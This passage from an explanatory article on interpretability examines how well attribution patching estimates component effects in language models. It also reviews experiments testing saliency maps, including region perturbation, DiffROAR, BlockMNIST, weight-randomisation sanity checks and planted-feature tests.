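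The new activation is one the model really produces, unlike the result of most tiny changes to a pixel or a word's vector. But it may never occur naturally together with the rest of the original prompt.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated effects with the effects of real replacements in a small model that completes documentation for Python code. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Yet on two of three tasks, they were better than earlier automated methods at finding the connections that researchers had identified as important. Separating important connections from unimportant ones evidently takes less precision than measuring each effect.

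### How close the estimates come

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the estimates on five families of language models. They averaged the errors for the five components with the largest real effects, then divided the average by the range of the real effects.

| Model | Choosing the right name | Choosing a larger number | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18% | 44% | – |
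| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

The errors can hide important components. In GPT-2, one attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) ranked seventh by its real effect on the name task but 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small.

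Zhang and Wang trace the errors mainly to curvature in the part of the network after the component. If δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives, the largest part of the error should be ½ δᵀHδ, which takes one more backward pass to compute. Adding this term reduced Llama's error on the name task from 20 to 8 per cent, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 4 per cent. For Pythia on the same task, the change was too large for a single correction, so adding the term raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, while using five steps reduced it to 18 per cent.

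Curvature does not seem to explain most of the error on factual recall. For Pythia, five corrected steps left an error of 64.4 per cent, and averaging the gradient over ten points along the change left 63.9 per cent. Both calculations should approach the real effect as the number of steps or points grows, but they agree closely with each other and not with the measured effects.

Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, where a token already receives almost all the attention. If the attention on a token is sigmoid(z) and a replacement changes z from 6 to −1, the attention falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.73. But the curve is almost flat at z = 6, so the gradient gives an estimated drop of only 0.017. Recomputing the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps largely solves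 this problem.

The other situation occurs when a component affects the output along several paths and the effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent gives a total of 0.01, a tenth of the real value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

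The estimates can also fail for an entire model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Changes to direction words had the largest positive estimated effect of any type of change, but their real effect was negative.

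Kramár and colleagues therefore use the gradient only to decide what to test first. They rank components by estimated effect and then make real replacements, starting from the top. This exposes components with overestimated effects, but a component with a badly underestimated effect may never be tested. To check for these, they replace random groups of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

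## Experiments on whether high-gradient inputs are the ones a model uses

One can check a first-order estimate by changing the input and running the model again. It is harder to check whether a saliency map shows the pixels a network uses, because nobody knows in advance which pixels those are. People can outline the object in a photograph, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a model's evidence may lie outside the outline. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that most of the high-gradient pixels in a photograph of a camera lay outside the camera, even after they ablated the image. They took this and similar examples as a sign that gradients often miss the relevant pixels, but that inference assumes the relevant pixels are on the object. Other experiments avoid this assumption by replacing pixels, retraining networks or planting features.

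### Replacing regions in heatmap order

In their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues proposed a test called region perturbation. They divide an image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by their brightness in the heatmap. They then fill the top-ranked square with random values, record the class score, and continue down the ranking until they have replaced 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image. If the heatmap ranks the squares well, the score should fall quickly. The measure of success is the average drop over all steps:

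AOPC = [sum over k = 0 to L of (original score − score after k replacements)] / (L + 1)

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and L is the number of squares replaced. The final figure is an average over many images.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, which contains photographs of objects, and from MIT Places and SUN397, which contain scenes. They compared gradient maps with relevance propagation, deconvolution and a random order. Deconvolution is an older method that also works backwards through the network but discards negative evidence. Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution and then the gradient maps. The gradient maps did worse than the random order on SUN397, but on MIT Places they were clearly better than random at first.

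The same network classified both sets of scenes but was trained only on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images were too unlike its training data, so the gradient was measured in a part of the input space where training had not shaped the network properly. This is plausible, since training does little to control the gradient in directions that the data do not cover.

All five researchers had also helped develop relevance propagation. They argue that the test does not favour their method, because it only assumes that a good heatmap ranks relevant pixels first. They also acknowledge that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". The gradient describes a change in one direction, whereas their test is meant to find regions where almost any change would damage the prediction. A gradient map can therefore do badly in this test even if a tiny, carefully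 chosen change would easily fool the network.

### Exact slopes that do worse than chance

The gradient can do worse than a random order even when it is exact and the image is perfectly ordinary. Suppose a score depends on three regions, each with a value between 0 and 1:

S = 4a + b − 2c, at a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and c = 0.9

The random values that replace a region average 0.5, so the score drops on average by the slope times the distance of the region's value from 0.5.

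| Region | Value | Slope | Average drop when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| b | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.9 | −2 | −0.8 |

A saliency map ranks the regions in the order a, c, b. Replacing them in this order gives total drops of 0, −0.8 and −0.4, and an AOPC of −0.30. A random order gives an average AOPC of −0.20, and the order b, a, c gives 0.10.

The average drops in the table are the regions' contributions, measured from a mid-grey baseline. In a linear model, region perturbation therefore measures how well a heatmap ranks regions by contribution. The saliency map fails here because region a has a steep slope but an average value, and because region c counts against the class, so replacing it raises the score. Samek and colleagues also dropped the signs of the gradients, which may partly explain the poor result on SUN397.

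### How to remove a pixel

The results of a removal test depend on how the pixels are removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists as factors the size of the altered patches, the values that replace them, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the correct one. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares several evaluations and finds no consistent ranking of gradient-based methods. Occlusion generally does well in these evaluations, which is unsurprising because, like the tests, it covers parts of the image and measures how the score changes.

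*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adds that the usual insertion and deletion tests do not check whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. Covering a dog's fur could lower the "dog" score a lot without showing why the network chose "dog" over "wolf".

A more basic problem is that an image full of random or blank patches is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the image is strange, regardless of what the patches covered. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed removing the pixels from the training images too and training a new network on the modified images. If the new network is still accurate, the missing pixels were not needed to predict the class. In their experiments, ranking pixels by plain gradients was no better than ranking them at random.

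### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, turned this idea into a direct comparison of high-gradient and low-gradient pixels, which they call DiffROAR. It has three steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Make two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k per cent of pixels in each image, the other keeps only the bottom k per cent, and both set all other pixels to zero.
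3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy and compare their accuracy on test images treated in the same way.

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive value means the high-gradient pixels carry more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting.

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR after ordinary training |
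|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | two hidden layers | positive for all k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | two hidden layers | no better than random for most k |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet50 | negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | negative for k below 40% |

For the two photograph datasets, new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

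Gradients highlighted informative pixels much better after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. They did so reasonably well on all four datasets, and DiffROAR rose further when the training allowed larger alterations. On SVHN, with 10 per cent of the pixels kept, DiffROAR was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than after ordinary training.

### What retraining can and cannot reveal

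DiffROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, and the new network may use information that the original did not. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, which determines the class, and the original network uses only one of them. Its gradient is large for that pixel and zero for the other, so the gradient ranking is correct. But a new network can classify every image correctly from either pixel, so DiffROAR is zero, the same as for a random ranking. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so DiffROAR scores near zero are hard to interpret.

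The negative values need another explanation, which may be that the pattern of blank pixels reveals the class. If the gradient is large on the object, the low-gradient pixels lie around it, and a new network could learn to recognise the object from the shape of the gap. Yang and colleagues warn of such leaks in their work on planted patterns. They also object that retraining replaces the model the map was meant to explain.

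A leak of this kind is unlikely to account for the whole result. Shah and colleagues also ran the comparison without retraining, so no network could learn from the gaps, and found a similar pattern, though it was less consistent between network designs. Skipping retraining brings back the problem of unfamiliar images. But the two versions have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is fairly good evidence that large gradients are a poor guide to informative pixels in ordinary image networks.

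### A square that says nothing about the class

Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image identified its class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

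The trained networks classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the square as well as the digit after ordinary training, and only the digit after adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was large at the square because other images have a digit there. They call this feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and not the square.

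This is strong evidence against reading a saliency map as showing what the network used in a given image. The gradient may still have measured sensitivity correctly. A network that has to find a digit in either half may well respond to small changes in both, even if blanking out the half without the digit does not change the prediction.

### Five places where the signal could be

A simpler dataset shows the difference exactly. Each example has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. The linear model S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every example correctly from the sign of S. For an example with the signal in x₃, the model gives the following values.

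| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ to x₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slope times value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slopes correctly show that changing any of the first five numbers would change the score, but only the contributions show which number produced it in this example.

A linear model has the same slopes for every example, so they cannot depend on where the signal is. A network with a hidden layer could, in principle, have a large slope only where the signal is, but Shah and colleagues prove that it need not. They consider networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer and a more general version of the dataset, with blocks of numbers and a little noise. They show that there is a max-margin classifier, one that separates the classes by the widest possible margin, whose gradient has the same length in every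 block where the signal could be and is zero in the blocks that never contain it.

Earlier work by Chizat and Bach connects the theorem to training. It shows that if gradient descent converges in such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier. The theorem proves that one such classifier has the leak, but not that all do. In practice, a network with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theorem describes, giving equal weight to all five places.

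The same example suggests why adversarial training helps. Shah and colleagues trained another network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in each number. The linear model cannot do this, because lowering all five numbers by 0.35 takes its score from 1 to −0.75 and flips the class. A model that ignores small values can:

S = sum over the first five numbers of [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)]

The same attack lowers this score only from 0.5 to 0.15, so the class stays the same. The score's slope is 1 for x₃ and zero for the four empty places, because a small change to a zero doesn't change the score. The robust network that Shah and colleagues trained also had a large gradient only at the signal. They leave open how adversarial training reduces leakage in real image networks.

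For a robust network, the gradient can be a much better guide to where the evidence is. But adversarial training produces a different network, and that network's clearer gradient map does not explain the ordinary network's predictions.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested only whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output. They also ran the test on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. A map that stays the same after all the weights are randomized cannot explain what the network had learned.

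The gradient maps changed when layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change, no matter how many layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. The outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible after several stages of randomization, although the signed values lost almost all correlation with the original map as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the pixel values.

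In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training examples. These networks did no better than chance on new images, and their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

A map that passes these tests depends on the network's weights, but it may not show the evidence for a prediction. In a linear model, the gradient consists of the weights, so it changes when they do, even if it ranks the inputs' contributions in the wrong order, as it did for the two investments. If we inverted every saliency map, so that the least sensitive pixels were brightest, the inverted maps would pass as easily as the originals. The gradient also doesn't reflect everything a network learns, since changing a bias added to the output doesn't affect it.

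Adebayo and colleagues also explain why a map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. They consider a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The slope at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. That pattern is constant across a uniform area, so the slope is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random. A visible outline is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise the object. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

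### Planting a feature

Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, accept that gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but report experiments in which the gradients did not necessarily identify the important features. Testing this requires knowing which features are important. One way to know is to plant a feature and make sure that the model relies on it.

Sarpong and Commey describe a version of this experiment for text. Researchers add a word that gives away the label, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether an explanation method ranks it near the top. Sarpong and Commey argue that this test can show what the model relies on, while passages marked by human readers cannot.

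Yang and colleagues used planted patterns to apply the same idea to images. They compared nine methods, including the plain gradient, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a dataset of traffic signs. They judged each method by how much of the pattern its highest-ranked pixels covered, and by whether restoring those pixels from the clean image removed the false prediction.

Gradient-based methods were the best group on CIFAR-10, while integrated gradients and related methods were best on traffic signs and more consistent across datasets. Both groups generally beat Grad-CAM and similar methods. The gradient-based methods worked better when positive and negative values were treated alike. Among these experiments, these results are the most favourable to saliency maps. The experiment also avoids the worst problems of removal tests, because the network stays the same and the replacement pixels come from a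 real image.

However, these measurements use only images that contain the pattern. A map that is bright wherever the pattern could appear would also score well, so the measurements do not detect feature leakage.

Methods designed to measure contributions can also fail in tests where researchers know which features the model uses. *Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained on images with a watermark that predicted the class, a watermark that did not, or no watermark. It tested deconvolution, integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two variants of relevance propagation, but not the plain gradient. The attributions depended mainly on how conspicuous the feature was, not on whether it was informative for the task. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, by Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, used synthetic images to control how complex a model's reasoning was, and also found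 significant limitations in existing methods.

### Separating evidence from fragility

A model can react strongly to a change in its input without relying on the feature that changed. *DECAF* (You, 2026) separates sensitivity from reliance by comparing two versions of an input that differ in one factor, such as the background of a photograph. Both versions start from the same uninformative image, such as a blur, and become clearer in steps. At each step, the method records the difference between the model's scores for the two versions.

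What these differences mean depends on the final one, when both versions are fully visible. If the final difference is large enough to matter, differences with the same sign count as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction. If it is close to zero, all the differences count as fragility. For example, if the differences are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the 0.1 and 0.3 are evidence and the −0.2 is contradiction. If the last difference were 0 instead of 0.3, the 0.1 and −0.2 would both be fragility.

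You's tests of the method covered 72 image classifiers and used photographs with swapped backgrounds. In 8,289 comparisons between cases with almost the same total response, the largest of the three quantities matched a separately measured behaviour 96.4 per cent of the time, while the total response alone matched it 35.0 per cent of the time. The total is a weak competitor, because a single number gives no reason to choose one of three categories over another, but the result does confirm that the size of a response does not show what kind of response it is.

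The fragility measure does not use gradients, but it was compared with SmoothGrad, which averages them. One test used pairs of images in which swapping the background hardly changed the output. The task was to identify the pairs for which other disturbances to the background would still change the prediction or shift its probability considerably. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SmoothGrad scored 0.635 and the fragility measure scored 0.878.

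SmoothGrad did much worse at ranking the parts of an image by importance. On DINOv2, a vision model with about a billion parameters, SmoothGrad's rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.042, compared with 0.213 for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad's averaged gradients were somewhat informative about fragility but almost useless for ranking parts, as one would expect of a measure of sensitivity. However, the two tests used different models and images, and the plain gradient might have scored differently.

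### A fair test for each reading

Removal tests judge sensitivity scores as if they measured an input's contribution to the prediction, or the closely related effect of removing it. This is fair only if someone presents a saliency map as showing what the model used, as people often do. A map meant only to show sensitivity needs a different test.

| Reading of the map | What to change | What the map should predict |
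|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | each pixel, by a small fixed amount | the size of the change in the score |
| Contribution | pixels, from their actual values to a stated baseline | the change in the score, with its sign |
| Location of the evidence | a planted feature, present in some images and absent in others | a bright spot only where the feature is present |

In the example with three regions, shifting a, b or c by 0.01 changes the score by 0.04, 0.01 or 0.02, respectively. The saliency map's order of a, c, b is then correct, although it did worse than chance when random values replaced the regions. The gradient always ranks the regions correctly if the steps are small enough and the function is smooth at that point. It is therefore more useful to know how large the steps can be before the ranking becomes wrong, which none of the removal tests described here measures.

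A test of contributions has to use the same baseline as the method it evaluates. If integrated gradients starts from a black image and the test fills regions with random colours, a low score may only mean that the baselines differ. Simulated data, such as the regression by Koenen and Wright, avoid this problem because the formula that generated the data gives the correct contributions for any baseline.

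Testing where a model's evidence lies requires places where the feature could appear but does not, as BlockMNIST shows. It also requires checking that the model uses the feature, since it may ignore a planted mark if the rest of the image is informative enough.

*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies neural networks to a problem in topology, measures sensitivity and reliance separately. Sensitivity is how fast the output changes with a feature, and reliance is how much the model depends on the feature to classify examples correctly. The paper notes that the features that rank highly on one measure often differ from those that rank highly on the other.

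### Saliency maps in an audit

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of methods for understanding AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend saliency maps and other input attribution methods for triage, debugging and initial auditing, because they require few enough resources to use on a large scale. They consider these methods insufficient on their own for explaining a model's internal computation. For that, they recommend mechanistic analysis, which intervenes on the model's internal parts but requires far more resources and is often incomplete.

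The survey describes input attribution as showing which inputs matter for a prediction. This overstates what the plain gradient shows, since in BlockMNIST the gradient was also large at the square, which hardly affected any prediction. In triage, such false alarms do little harm if the auditor follows them up. Barez and colleagues mention ablating the highlighted inputs to test whether they play a causal role, and blanking out the square would have shown in one run whether the model relied on it. Features that the model uses but the map does not highlight are a greater risk, because an auditor who follows up only the highlighted inputs will never test them.
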